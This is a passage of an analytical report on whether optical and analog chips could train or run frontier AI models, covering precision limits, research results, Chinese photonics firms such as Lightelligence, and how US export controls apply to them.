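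Optical interconnect makes clusters of conventional chips faster. When thousands of GPUs train one model, each must exchange results with others before the next step can begin. Suppose a step takes one second, with 0.7 seconds spent calculating and 0.3 seconds waiting for data. Halving the wait shortens the step to 0.85 seconds, so the same GPUs complete about 18 percent more steps. Lightmatter's M1000 offers up to 114 trillion bits per second for a package of chips, about eight times what one Nvidia B200 sends and receives over its own links.

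Better links also make it easier to combine many weaker chips, including those below the export thresholds. BIS made a chip's link speed a criterion when it created entry 3A090 in 2022, but dropped that criterion a year later. Faster optical links therefore don't bring an otherwise unlisted chip under the AI chip rules.

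## Could these chips train or run a frontier model?

Today's optical and analog chips could not train a frontier model. Running one is more plausible, because a finished model tolerates errors that would ruin training, but nobody has done it at anything near frontier scale. The largest training run with an optical device in the loop produced a network of about a billion weights, and that network ran on ordinary digital chips. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion.

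### One training step on analog hardware

For a layer with weight matrix W, the chip computes y = Wx for each example in a batch during the forward pass, as it does in inference, and 8-bit precision is usually enough.

In the backward pass, the chip multiplies an error signal δ from the layer above by the transposed weight matrix to get Wᵀδ. An electronic crossbar can do this with the same cells by putting voltages on the output wires and reading currents from the input wires. An interferometer mesh can do it by sending light through in reverse. Either way, the array needs converters on both sides. Error signals can also be positive or negative, which is awkward for chips that represent numbers by the power of a beam.

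The next step is to compute the weight gradient, which measures how much each weight contributed to the error. For a batch of B examples it is G = (1/B) Σ δxᵀ, with one term per example. Low precision does most of its damage in this sum because the terms largely cancel. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two contributions, +10.0 and −9.9, whose true sum is 0.1. A 1 percent error in either term is about as large as that sum.

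The same team trained a small text model on Shakespeare, entirely on digital hardware, to see which numbers could be kept at low precision. Using 8 bits for the weights, or for the activations (the values that pass between layers), gave almost the same final result as 16 bits. Using 8 bits for the gradients ruined the training, even though the additions still ran at 32 bits.

Finally, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, adjusts W. The changes are tiny, but each programming pulse moves an analog cell's conductance by some minimum amount. If the smallest pulse shifts a weight by 0.001 and the required change is 0.00002, the hardware must either skip the update or make one 50 times too large. Upward and downward pulses also differ in size, depending on the cell's state, so a weight that receives equal numbers of both still drifts. *Algorithm for Training Neural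 Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019) treats this drift as an unintended second objective that competes with the training objective.

Most analog cells are poorly suited to having their weights rewritten at every training step. A run on ten trillion tokens in batches of ten million takes a million steps, at least ten times as many write cycles as flash cells can withstand. With elements that don't wear out, such as electro-optic modulators, the writing time can be spread over a large batch. At 50 billion inputs per second, an array needs 0.2 milliseconds to process ten million tokens, so a few microseconds of writing add little. The burden then shifts to memory, because the system has to keep each layer's inputs until the backward pass. For a layer 4,096 values wide, the inputs for ten million tokens take up 41 gigabytes at 8 bits.

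Small arrays make the memory problem worse. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16 × 16 optical core with a calculated peak of 51.2 trillion operations per second when it receives 50 billion input vectors per second. Each vector holds 16 numbers, so at 8 bits the core takes in 0.8 terabytes per second and puts out at least as much. Together that is about half the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia H100, but the core's peak speed is less than 3 percent of the H100's 8-bit speed. On-chip memory could absorb part of this traffic, as it does in a GPU, and a larger array would need less traffic per operation.

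A model spread over many chips also needs network bandwidth. When several copies of a model train on different data, they have to add up their gradients at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each, that means 200 gigabytes per copy. Using slower chips means using more of them, which increases this traffic. The optical links that companies now sell would help, but they help GPUs just as much.

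### What researchers have trained with light

*Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (Pai, Sun and colleagues, 2022; published in *Science* in 2023) reported the first backpropagation on a photonic chip. The team sent the input forwards through an interferometer mesh, then the error signal backwards, then a combination of the two forwards. To get the gradient for each phase shifter, they subtracted the light power there in the first two passes from the power in the third and halved the result. A digital chip would need a long series of multiply-accumulate operations for the same calculation.

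The network had three layers, all run on one 4 × 4 mesh, with a few dozen adjustable phases in total. It was trained on 200 points to tell whether a point lay inside a circle. It classified 96 percent of 50 test points correctly, but the researchers calculated that score by putting the learned settings into an ideal digital model. When the network was trained to separate two interlocking crescents, its training accuracy was only 87 percent because the chip measured phases too inaccurately. With correct phases from a simulation, accuracy rose to 95 percent. In a separate test, the gradient measurements became less accurate as the settings approached their targets, when gradients are small and precision matters most. Some runs took 31 hours, mainly because a camera had to move over the chip to read each spot. Built-in detectors would remove that delay.

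Sending light backwards requires very careful alignment. *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using optical systems that are symmetric from front to back, so an error signal sent forwards carries the same information as one sent backwards. The paper's eight-layer network sorted small images of clothing into ten categories with 92.5 percent accuracy. When the same design was trained in simulation, its accuracy fell from 96 percent in the simulation to 58.8 percent on the hardware. This is good evidence that optical networks benefit from training on their own hardware. On harder photographs in only four categories, however, a nonlinear version reached about 60 percent, where guessing gives 25.

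Ren and colleagues also ran a complete training loop on their 2026 core, including the forward products, error signals and the products that form the gradients. The task was noisy exclusive-or, a standard toy problem, with 200 samples, and the network reached 94 percent accuracy.

Only one experiment with light has passed a billion weights, and it avoided most of the difficulties above by running the model itself on digital chips. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes training a Transformer with 1.07 billion weights using an algorithm called direct feedback alignment, which replaces the layer-by-layer backward pass. The algorithm multiplies the final error by a random matrix and sends the result to every block of the network at once. Over time, the forward weights adapt until this random feedback becomes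 useful. Only the random multiplication was done with light, on a LightOn-type device whose weights are fixed and random. The error signals could be reduced to −1, 0 or 1 with no noticeable loss in performance.

The optical signal directly trained 330 million of the weights. The training text was about 1.2 million tokens of movie dialogue, and the model processed only 24 tokens at a time instead of the usual thousand or so. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 hours for ordinary backpropagation in the same configuration, and the model's text lacked logical connections from one line to the next. The method did better on climate prediction, where the inputs and outputs are very large and the device's size is an advantage, and roughly matched backpropagation. In timing tests on plain networks, it was about 2 percent faster than backpropagation at the largest size, 96 layers of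 3,080 neurons.

*In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a commercially available language model, connected to the experiment, characterized an optical network and tuned it using only measurements. The tuning worked about as well as backpropagation through a calibrated model. Experts usually do this work by hand, so automating it could speed up research, but it does not make the networks larger.

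*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2024) compared the known training methods for optical, analog and other physical networks. Some methods treat the hardware as a black box, adjust the weights slightly and measure how the error changes. Their training time grows with the number of weights, which rules them out for large models. According to the review, an ideal method should work without a mathematical model of the hardware, be faster and use less energy than digital training, and cope with noise and differences between chips. No method fully met even one of these conditions, and the review called physical networks "far from competitive" with digital ones. The version published in *Nature* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2025) still reported no method that had scaled to large models with the performance of backpropagation.

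### Keeping the gradients digital

The best case for training on these chips is for combining analog and digital hardware. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a promising direction, with analog crossbars computing the large matrix products and digital logic handling the sensitive sums and the weight updates.

IBM's researchers had first tried to fix the analog update. Their 2019 algorithm, Tiki-Taka, splits the calculation between two parts that continually exchange information, which cancels much of the drift from uneven pulses. In simulations of three types of network, Tiki-Taka on uneven devices did as well as ordinary training on ideal ones. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) later proved that plain gradient descent on such devices keeps a residual error, while Tiki-Taka converges exactly. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory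 Hardware Acceleration Kit* (2023), a guide to the company's simulation software, describes a mixed-precision option that accumulates gradients digitally, which removes the accumulation error but gives up the analog speedup for that step.

Wu and colleagues at Cornell, IBM and Sandia National Laboratories have taken the mixed scheme to the largest size so far. Analog arrays handle the forward and backward products, while digital circuits calculate the gradients, run the optimizer and keep a running remainder for every weight. In the example above, where the smallest pulse is 0.001 and each step requires 0.00002, the remainder grows for 50 steps before the controller sends one pulse. This also reduces wear, because the cell is written once instead of 50 times.

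The team tested the scheme in simulations based on measured devices, training Transformers of 6.8 million to 123.6 million weights from scratch on web text. Models trained with an older mixed scheme learned nothing, and their loss, the standard measure of prediction error, stayed near 10.8, about what random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give. At a medium model size, the new scheme reached a loss of 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training. Loss fell with model size at almost the same rate for both, with exponents of −0.231 and −0.238.

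If those fits hold, an analog run could match a digital one by using about a third more weights. Since the training data would grow in proportion, the analog run would need about 1.8 times as much computing. That would be tolerable if the analog steps were efficient enough, but the simulation doesn't show that they are, because it assumes 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs and leaves out their energy, area and delay. The main experiments also used a single random seed, and the largest model was tiny by frontier standards.

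| Experiment | Physical part | Weights trained | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues | Interferometer mesh | A few dozen | About 1 in 5 billion |
| Xue and colleagues | Free-space optics | Millions | Roughly 1 in 100,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | Analog memory, simulated | 123.6 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed random optical matrix | 330 million by light | 1 in 530 |

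Computing gradients digitally also limits how much the scheme can speed up training. The forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient sum each take about the same number of MACs, so about a third of the arithmetic stays on digital chips. Even if the analog arrays did the rest instantly, the arithmetic would run at most about three times as fast with the same number of digital chips.

Developers of digital models have been moving to lower-precision numbers, which makes analog forward and backward products more acceptable but doesn't solve the gradient problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with 8-bit numbers in most matrix products, and Momeni and colleagues cite language models whose weights take only three values. But a digital chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers still adds up the products at higher precision, whereas an analog array rounds the sum itself when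 the ADC reads it. Developers of digital models also keep a precise copy of every weight to collect the small changes.

Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task, is much easier. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) keep the pretrained weights fixed on analog arrays and train only small add-on matrices. Their corrections for noisy inputs improved results on language models of up to 8 billion weights. A developer could use this method to customize an existing frontier model, but not to create one.

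### What faster multiplication buys

If multiplication takes 60 percent of a program's running time, a processor that multiplied infinitely fast would make the program only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 percent goes to moving data, applying nonlinear functions and waiting for other chips. A processor that multiplied ten times as fast would give a speedup of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. The 60 percent is an assumption, and the real share depends on the model and the machine. At 90 percent the limit would be a tenfold speedup, and at 30 percent it would be about 1.4.

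This is why a company can truthfully claim that its matrix core is 50 times faster than a GPU while its customers see their programs run about twice as fast. The limit can rise if designers put the money and power they save on multiplication into memory and links. But GPU designers also add memory and links, so an optical chip has no special advantage there.

### A frontier run in photonic chips

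Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Completing a run of that size in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The last column of the table is that rate divided by each chip's peak speed.

| Chip | Peak operations per second | Precision | Chips needed at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 16 bits | 26,000 |
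| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion | 16 bits | 185,000 |
| Lightmatter processor | 65.5 or 131 trillion | 16 bits, by the company's description | 440,000 to 880,000 |
| Core by Ren and colleagues | 51.2 trillion | About 8 effective bits | 1.1 million |
| Lightelligence PACE | 2.7 trillion | About 7.6 effective bits | 21 million |

Lightmatter's figure is a range because it is unclear whether the company counts a MAC as one operation or two. The figure for the core by Ren and colleagues is generous because it appears to count both of the wavelengths that together carry one signed number. Counting signed products would double the requirement to about 2.3 million. The group also measured the speed of the input modulators but did not run the whole core at that rate. Chips in real clusters run well below peak speed, so the requirement in every row should probably be two or three times larger.

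Precision matters more than any of these adjustments. The 5 × 10²⁶ figure counts operations on digital numbers, mostly of about 16 bits, and an analog operation with 8 effective bits is a poor substitute when summing gradients. If digital chips handled the gradients, the run would need about 750,000 of the optical cores and 8,600 B200s, so a developer hoping to train outside the chip rules would still need thousands of chips that the rules cover.

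Storage is another obstacle. All 1.1 million cores together hold about 290 million weights, so for a model with 100 billion weights they would have to reload some 350 times in each forward pass. Lightmatter's processors would also use more power than the B200s. They would draw 34 to 69 megawatts without any high-bandwidth memory, while the B200s would draw 26 megawatts with it.

Dividing by peak speed can also make a device look much better than it is. The optical device that Wang and colleagues used can only multiply by a fixed random matrix, yet by the same arithmetic, 39,000 such devices would be enough, at 1,500 trillion operations per second each.

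### Attention and the weights that never sit still

Inference requires no gradients or weight updates, so a finished model's weights can stay in an array for months. Even flash cells, which training would wear out, suit inference. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026), a project with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA, describes a flash-based analog block that stores 4.8 million weights per square millimeter. At that density, a trillion weights would take up about 0.21 square meters of silicon, or about three standard wafers, not counting the digital circuits.

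The difficulty is attention, which multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text. For each token, a Transformer calculates three lists of numbers called the query, key and value. It multiplies each query by the keys of all earlier tokens to get scores, which it uses to take a weighted average of the values.

Attention's share of the arithmetic grows with the length of the text. In a standard Transformer of width d, each layer takes about 12d² MACs per token for its weight tables and about 2nd for attention over n earlier tokens. At a width of 10,000, attention is less than 2 percent of the arithmetic with a context of 1,000 tokens and about 63 percent with 100,000. If attention stayed on digital chips at the longer length, an infinitely fast array for the weight tables would make the arithmetic only 1.6 times as fast. Fixed-weight chips would therefore suit short chats much better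 than long documents or software agents that work for hours, although some newer models do less attention arithmetic by attending to only part of the text.

Capacitor-based arrays are more likely to handle attention than chips that use heaters, flash or phase-change cells. The model reuses each key for every later token in the conversation, so an array of fast, durable memory cells could hold keys much as it holds weights.

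Some optical designs take both inputs at run time. *MDTransformer* (2026) proposes a photonic accelerator that does this, as an alternative to the dot-product units in earlier photonic designs for Transformers. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum-and-difference method as the designs that stream weights as light, but forms the sum and difference in the electrical signals that drive an interferometer.

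The flexibility roughly doubles the energy used per operation, because the chip has to convert both inputs every time. Ning and colleagues project that a scaled-up design would perform 9.52 trillion operations per second per watt with fixed weights and 4.60 when both inputs change. An Nvidia B200 reaches about 4.5 at 8 bits, and its power figure includes memory. The photonic prototype uses slow heaters and processes 12,500 symbols per second, about 80,000 times slower than an array running at 1 gigahertz. The group also had to train its models with a simulation of the chip's noise, because ordinary digital models lose accuracy on the hardware. Adapting a frontier model to such a chip would probably require some extra training on GPUs.

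Ren and colleagues also ran attention on their core, using a small four-layer language model that sorts news articles into four categories. The chip averaged 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.0 percent for the electronic version. All the category scores are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests that each category was tested on only 50 articles. If so, the gap amounts to five articles out of 200, and the experiment provides little evidence about larger models.

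The case for optical inference on large models rests mostly on projections. Momeni and colleagues relay an estimate that optical hardware could be about 100 times more energy efficient than the best digital chips of 2023 at running current language models, even counting the energy used to load weights from memory, and 10,000 times or more for far larger models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the same research more cautiously, noting that the benefit appears mainly at large model and batch sizes, where the gains from the optical step exceed the fixed overhead of conversion. Nobody has built optical hardware on that scale. Momeni and colleagues expect that a commercial product would need to be at least thousands of times more energy efficient than digital chips, because digital chips keep improving and so much software and equipment already depends on them.

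### Why running models could be enough

A chip that can run models but not train them could still add to the computing available for frontier AI, most simply by freeing GPUs. A company that uses half its GPUs to serve customers could move that work to optical or analog chips and double the number of GPUs it has for training.

Reinforcement learning is a more direct use, because generating the attempts is inference. By the rough count used earlier, generating a token takes one MAC per weight and learning from it takes three. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, generation's share rises to 77 percent (10 of every 13 MACs). Generation can take an even larger share of GPU time, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of the GPU idle while it waits for memory.

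Synthetic data works in a similar way. A strong model generates text, worked solutions or code that a developer uses to train another model. Producing ten trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion active weights takes about 10²⁴ MACs, a third of the compute needed to train a model of that size on those tokens. The developer can spread this work across many sites with slow links between them, because the separate copies of the model don't need to exchange gradients.

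Serving capacity also matters because, as Ning and colleagues point out, reasoning models improve their answers by using more computing on each one. A developer with more inference capacity can therefore get better results from the same weights.

Analog in-memory chips look better suited than optical ones to supply this computing. A GPU has to read every active weight from memory for each token, so an H100 running a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights can generate only about 30 tokens per second for a single user. GPUs recover most of the lost efficiency by serving many users at once. An analog in-memory array multiplies by the weights where they are stored, so it doesn't have to fetch them. Most optical designs store too few weights to do the same, and those that stream weights as light have to fetch every one from memory.

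No one has publicly shown a photonic or analog chip running a model large enough to settle the question, such as an open model with 70 billion weights, at its normal accuracy. The networks that IBM and Lightmatter have run are hundreds of times smaller.

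## Would optical computing let China avoid chip controls?

Optical computing could free China from the limits on manufacturing tools for the part of an AI chip that does multiplication. The digital circuits and memory around it would still depend on suppliers that foreign governments restrict. No Chinese optical chip has yet done enough useful work to make up for that dependence.

A Chinese company that makes its own chips and uses them at home needs no American license, so export controls constrain it by limiting its supplies. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States also restricts advanced memory and the chips that foreign foundries make for Chinese designers. An optical chip helps only if it needs less of the restricted machinery, memory or foundry work.

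### "Change lanes and overtake"

The Chinese argument starts with lithography. Extreme-ultraviolet machines print the smallest features of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. Optical chips don't need extreme-ultraviolet machines, because much older ones can print their wide light channels.

Some prominent Chinese economists conclude that photonic chips can let China bypass the competition in electronic chips, where it is behind. *Controlling Light*, an analysis by Matthew Reynolds at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, translates statements by several of them. Chen Wenling, of a government-backed think tank, said in March 2023 that photonics could let China "change lanes and overtake", a phrase for leapfrogging a rival by moving to a new technology. She expected a photonic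 production line to be ready that year and to "completely change the chip technology route". Yao Yang, a dean at Peking University, said the same month that photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete, so American restrictions amounted to the United States "shooting themselves in the foot". The president of Sintone, the Beijing company reported to be building the line Chen described, said China could make the chips at home because they need no extreme-ultraviolet machines. The line's status was unclear when Reynolds wrote in late 2023.

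Yichen Shen, the founder of Lightelligence, made a more modest claim that is easier to test. He told a 2020 conference in Suzhou that photonic chips are "not particularly dependent on manufacturing processes", so his company could pair them with 28-nanometer electronics and get the effect of 7-nanometer chips. His approach would still need electronics, but the optical part would make up for their older manufacturing process.

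Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, described the wider strategy to the People's Daily as "replacing physics with mathematics, Moore's law with non-Moore approaches", and connecting many chips to make up for the weakness of each one. All About Industries includes photonics among these approaches.

### State plans and production lines

China's government has backed photonics for about a decade. The 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025) listed it among the fields for new national laboratories. In February 2023, Gong Qihuang, an optics specialist who is president of Peking University, addressed a Politburo study session on scientific self-reliance. CSIS treats this as circumstantial evidence of interest, since nobody appears to have published an account of his talk.

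The most concrete result is a production line in Wuxi for thin-film lithium niobate, the material that Q.ANT uses. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University center called CHIPX announced in June 2025 that it had completed the line, which can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, about 12 times as many as Q.ANT's line in Stuttgart. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, notes in *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips* that it is still a research line. MERICS also explains that China can build such lines because it has plenty of the older machinery they need and because much of the technique carries over from fiber optics and lasers.

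According to All About Industries, Chinese manufacturers have about 42 percent of world capacity in thin-film lithium niobate but only about 4 percent of the market for especially fast laser chips. That weakness probably matters more for data links than for processors, because most optical processors use steady lasers and separate modulators.

On June 11, 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened a joint laboratory for photonic computing chips, which state media called the country's first of its kind. Shanghai officials said they had coordinated funding for it from several science programs. The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026), which reported the opening, also mentions a much larger plan, said to be worth $295 billion, for data centers that run mostly on domestic chips by 2028. Those will have to be conventional chips,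 because Lightelligence hopes to give customers samples of its first processor designed for large language models in 2027.

### Lightelligence's processors

Lightelligence has demonstrated the most of any Chinese company in the field. Shen founded it in 2017, soon after earning a doctorate at MIT, and nearly all its 257 employees work in China. Its PACE processor, the 64 × 64 array described earlier, does best at optimization problems such as max-cut, which involves dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The chip repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix, taking about 5 nanoseconds each time. In its draft listing document for the Hong Kong stock exchange, Lightelligence (2026) says PACE solved the core of such problems more than 100 times faster than a comparable GPU. The test suits PACE unusually well because the matrix fits in the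 array and never changes, and because a GPU leaves most of its capacity unused on a matrix that small.

PACE 2, from March 2025, has a 128 × 128 array with more than 40,000 photonic components on a 600-square-millimeter chip. It runs at 1 gigahertz and produces 8-bit outputs. If it takes in full 8-bit inputs on every cycle, it performs 16.4 trillion MACs per second, about 5 percent of the 8-bit peak of Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100. Shen's 2020 claim has therefore not come true on throughput.

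Lightelligence also says that PACE 2 can run Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and calls this a first for hybrid optical computing. It doesn't report the speed or accuracy, or how much of the arithmetic is done optically. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion weights and the array holds 16,384, so one pass through the model would require loading new weights about 427,000 times. If each load took a microsecond, loading alone would take 0.4 seconds per pass, however fast the optical computation was. Processing many users' text in one pass would reduce the loading time per user.

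The next chip, PACE 3, should have a 256 × 256 array and accept 16-bit floating-point numbers. Lightelligence is designing it for decoding, the stage in which a language model generates its answer one token at a time. The company planned a first manufacturing run in the first half of 2026. Its document also states that many universities already use PACE 3, but this must be a mistaken reference to an earlier model, since PACE 3 was still being designed. At 1 gigahertz, an array of that size would reach about a fifth of the A100's 8-bit peak. The electronic chip beside the array will also do some of the arithmetic, so the total could be higher.

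### Who buys them

The company's sales are mostly of optical links. The accounts that Lightelligence (2026) filed with the document give this breakdown, in millions of yuan:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical interconnect | 0 | 47.0 | 84.3 |
| Optical computing, products | 4.6 | 3.0 | 20.2 |
| Optical computing, services | 33.6 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 38.2 | 60.2 | 106.4 |

Lightelligence's optical computing revenue was 22.1 million yuan (about $3.2 million) in 2025, less than in 2023. More than half came from one customer, which paid 11.86 million yuan for a "cluster" that is really a server system containing several PACE 2 cards. The category also includes simulation software, teaching kits and OptiHummingbird, which uses light to connect electronic chips. The company's other income, mainly government grants, was 191.7 million yuan in 2025, or 1.8 times its sales.

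Lightelligence raised HK$2.5 billion ($323 million) when it listed on April 28, 2026, and its shares rose by as much as 408 percent that day, according to China Daily (2026). Kenny Ng, a strategist at Everbright Securities International, told the newspaper that the company had yet to generate meaningful revenue and that investors were betting on later growth.

Lightelligence's interconnects may help Chinese AI sooner than its processors. The company has installed optical links in three clusters of about 1,000 GPUs each, and says they raised the share of peak speed that goes into useful work by more than 50 percent on average. If so, 1,000 Chinese GPUs would do the work of more than 1,500 with older links. The Standard's *Lightelligence jumps 380 per cent on HKEX debut* reports that the company developed LightSphere X, a system that joins GPUs by switching light paths, with the chip designer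 Biren and the equipment maker ZTE. The effect on China as a whole is still small. Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives the company 1.4 percent of the Chinese market for optical links within tightly coupled groups of chips. KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push* cites a share of 88.3 percent, but only among independent suppliers.

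### Results from universities and the Academy of Sciences

Chinese laboratories have published larger numbers than Lightelligence has. Of the results below, only the one for PACE 2 involves a language model.

| System | Headline result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence PACE | Over 100 times faster than a GPU at max-cut | Narrow task |
| Lightelligence PACE 2 | Runs Llama 2 | Language model, no published speed |
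| Tsinghua ACCEL | 3,000 times faster than a GPU | Narrow task (image recognition) |
| Tsinghua Taichi II | 1,000 times as energy efficient as an H100 | Narrow task (image recognition) |
| Meteor-1 | 2,560 trillion operations per second | Theoretical peak |
| Peking University solver | 24-bit answers from 3-bit memory cells | Narrow task (small equations) |

ACCEL, a chip that a Tsinghua University team described in 2023, passes light from a scene through a patterned plate and adds up the currents in an analog circuit, which avoids most conversions to digital form. According to CSIS, the Chinese foundry SMIC made it on a decades-old 180-nanometer process. That makes ACCEL the best example of the Chinese argument about tools. The comparison with a GPU holds only for the vision tasks the team chose, one of which was sorting photographs into just three categories.

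Chinese media gave the name Taichi II to the optical training system of Xue, Zhou and colleagues, described in the previous section. All About Industries calls the claim about its efficiency difficult to verify.

Meteor-1 comes from the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its designers kept the array small and sent more than 100 wavelengths through it at once, each carrying a separate calculation. Bork's *Chinese Team Develops A Novel Optical Chip* reports that the light source can supply more than 200 wavelengths. According to Macao News, the 2,560 trillion operations per second is a theoretical peak at 50 gigahertz.

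By a rough calculation, that peak assumes a 16 × 16 array working on 100 wavelengths at once. At 50 billion cycles per second, 2,560 trillion operations per second come to 51,200 per cycle, or 512 per wavelength, which is 256 MACs at two operations each. Such a chip would have to take in 1,600 numbers per cycle and read out as many results. At 8 bits, the input alone would be 80 terabytes per second, more than 20 times what an H100's memory can deliver. By the converter model used earlier, 8-bit converters for the inputs and outputs would draw about 1,000 watts. The peak therefore describes what the optics could do if the electronics could move data in and out fast enough. Neither account mentions a neural network running at that speed.

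The Peking University work uses electrical resistive memory instead of light. In October 2025 a group led by Sun Zhong reported solving equations of the form Ax = b on crossbars whose cells hold only 3 bits. One crossbar, with feedback amplifiers, finds a rough answer. Other arrays multiply that answer by A more precisely to find the remaining error, and the first crossbar then solves for a correction. Repeating this gave answers with 24-bit precision, close to that of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. This is a real advance on the problem of low precision in analog chips.

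However, the largest matrix was 16 × 16, and the test application was separating wireless signals that arrive at many antennas. The widely reported figure of 1,000 times a GPU's throughput is a projection for larger hardware. Some methods for training neural networks solve similar equations, but with vastly larger matrices.

### The skeptics' case

Reynolds concluded in 2023 that practical optical computing was "possibly years, if not decades away", but he warned Washington not to assume that a lack of advanced tools would permanently limit Chinese chips. He objected that photonic processors could do only a few kinds of calculation and would need new operating systems and applications. Chinese teams have since built bigger arrays, but both objections still hold. Zou Weiwen, who directs the new Shanghai laboratory, told reporters that the field faces "fundamental scientific challenges" and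 lacks mature software and algorithms.

Lightelligence lists much the same obstacles for PACE 3. Few developers know how to program optical hardware, and cautious customers are slow to move from a trial to an order. The company also doesn't yet know how many working chips it will get from each batch in volume production, which largely determines what each chip costs.

The forecasts in Lightelligence's listing document are also cautious. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that optical chips made up less than 0.5 percent of China's AI inference chips in 2025 and will reach 20 percent by 2040. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035, and a company about to sell shares is more likely to give a date that is too early than one that is too late. If 2035 is roughly right, China will depend on conventional chips for most of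 the next decade, and its progress in making them will matter much more than its optical research.

### Controls that still reach Chinese optical chips

American export controls on chipmaking tools, which began in October 2022, are aimed at Chinese factories that make logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nanometers and below. Optical dies like those in ACCEL, at 180 nanometers, or Lightmatter's processor, at 90 nanometers, don't need such factories.

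The companion chip is harder for China to make. According to CSIS, Lightmatter's electronics use a 12-nanometer process, which falls inside the restricted range. China can equip a 28-nanometer factory much more easily, but that process puts perhaps 13 million transistors on a square millimeter. Lightmatter's 50 billion transistors would then cover about 3,800 square millimeters, or at least five chips of the largest size lithography machines can print.

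China makes chips at about 7 nanometers, including Huawei's accelerators, with older lithography machines, but its capacity is limited. Every advanced wafer used for the digital half of an optical processor would be unavailable for ordinary accelerators. The optical half would therefore have to add more computing than China gave up, and no results so far suggest that it would.

**Foreign foundries.** Lightelligence had some of the chips for PACE 2 made at a foundry it doesn't name in Hsinchu, Taiwan. The description fits both TSMC and the smaller UMC, but TSMC is more likely. A first batch of wafers arrived in June 2024, while others stayed at the foundry awaiting instructions. In November 2024, the US government told some chipmakers to stop supplying certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. Lightelligence spent the next year negotiating for its remaining wafers, which the foundry released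 only after BIS classified PACE 2 on December 12, 2025.

This is a rare public sign that BIS has classified a photonic accelerator. The outcome is probably weak evidence of whether optical arithmetic counts toward TPP, since PACE 2 would score only about 262 even if it did. But the episode shows that export controls can delay a chip by a year even when it is far below the thresholds, because a nervous foundry may wait for an official answer.

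Lightelligence has since moved its manufacturing to mainland foundries, which it says match the Taiwanese foundry it used before. If it orders a companion chip at 16 nanometers or below from a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry presumption will apply, and a Chinese designer cannot overcome that presumption just by attesting to the chip's performance.

BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend may violate American rules, because their makers probably relied on American technology without a license. BIS can do little about their use inside China, but a Chinese optical chip above the thresholds would carry the same legal risk for customers outside China.

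**Memory.** Since December 2024 the United States has required a license to send high-bandwidth memory to China. Chinese manufacturers are developing their own but trail the leading suppliers in South Korea and the United States. Lightelligence's PACE 3 is especially vulnerable to this restriction because its array holds only 65,536 weights. It must repeatedly load new weights from memory, and the memory's speed will limit how fast it can do so. Lightelligence says that PACE 3 will have memory in the same package but describes that memory only as innovative.

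**Design software.** Chip designers lay out and check their circuits with electronic design automation software, a market dominated by American companies. Lightelligence's purchases from the United States rose from 26.3 million yuan in 2024 to 95.5 million in 2025, mainly because of this software. Its software licenses expire in late 2026 or early 2027, and the company acknowledges that a ban could cut it off from essential tools. The US government required export licenses for such software for about five weeks in mid-2025, then dropped the requirement. Chinese substitutes exist, and a company working at 28 nanometers could switch to them more easily than one designing the most advanced chips.

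Analog in-memory chips would ease the memory shortage more directly than optical ones. Factories can make resistive cells at 28 or 40 nanometers, which the main tool rules don't cover. The densest designs store weights in stacked flash, however, and the tool rules cover Chinese factories that make flash with 128 layers or more. A Chinese chip that ran a large language model from its own memory cells would weaken the memory controls more than a faster optical core would, but no Chinese group is known to have built one.

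## Could location checks and other required mechanisms be built into these chips?

Most optical and analog accelerators could support the location checks that US lawmakers have discussed, because the checks run on digital circuits that these products already contain. A lock that stops a diverted chip from working is harder to build, because it is effective only if a buyer cannot separate the optical or analog core from the electronics that drive it. Analog results also vary from run to run, which further complicates checks on what a chip has computed.

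### Timing a reply
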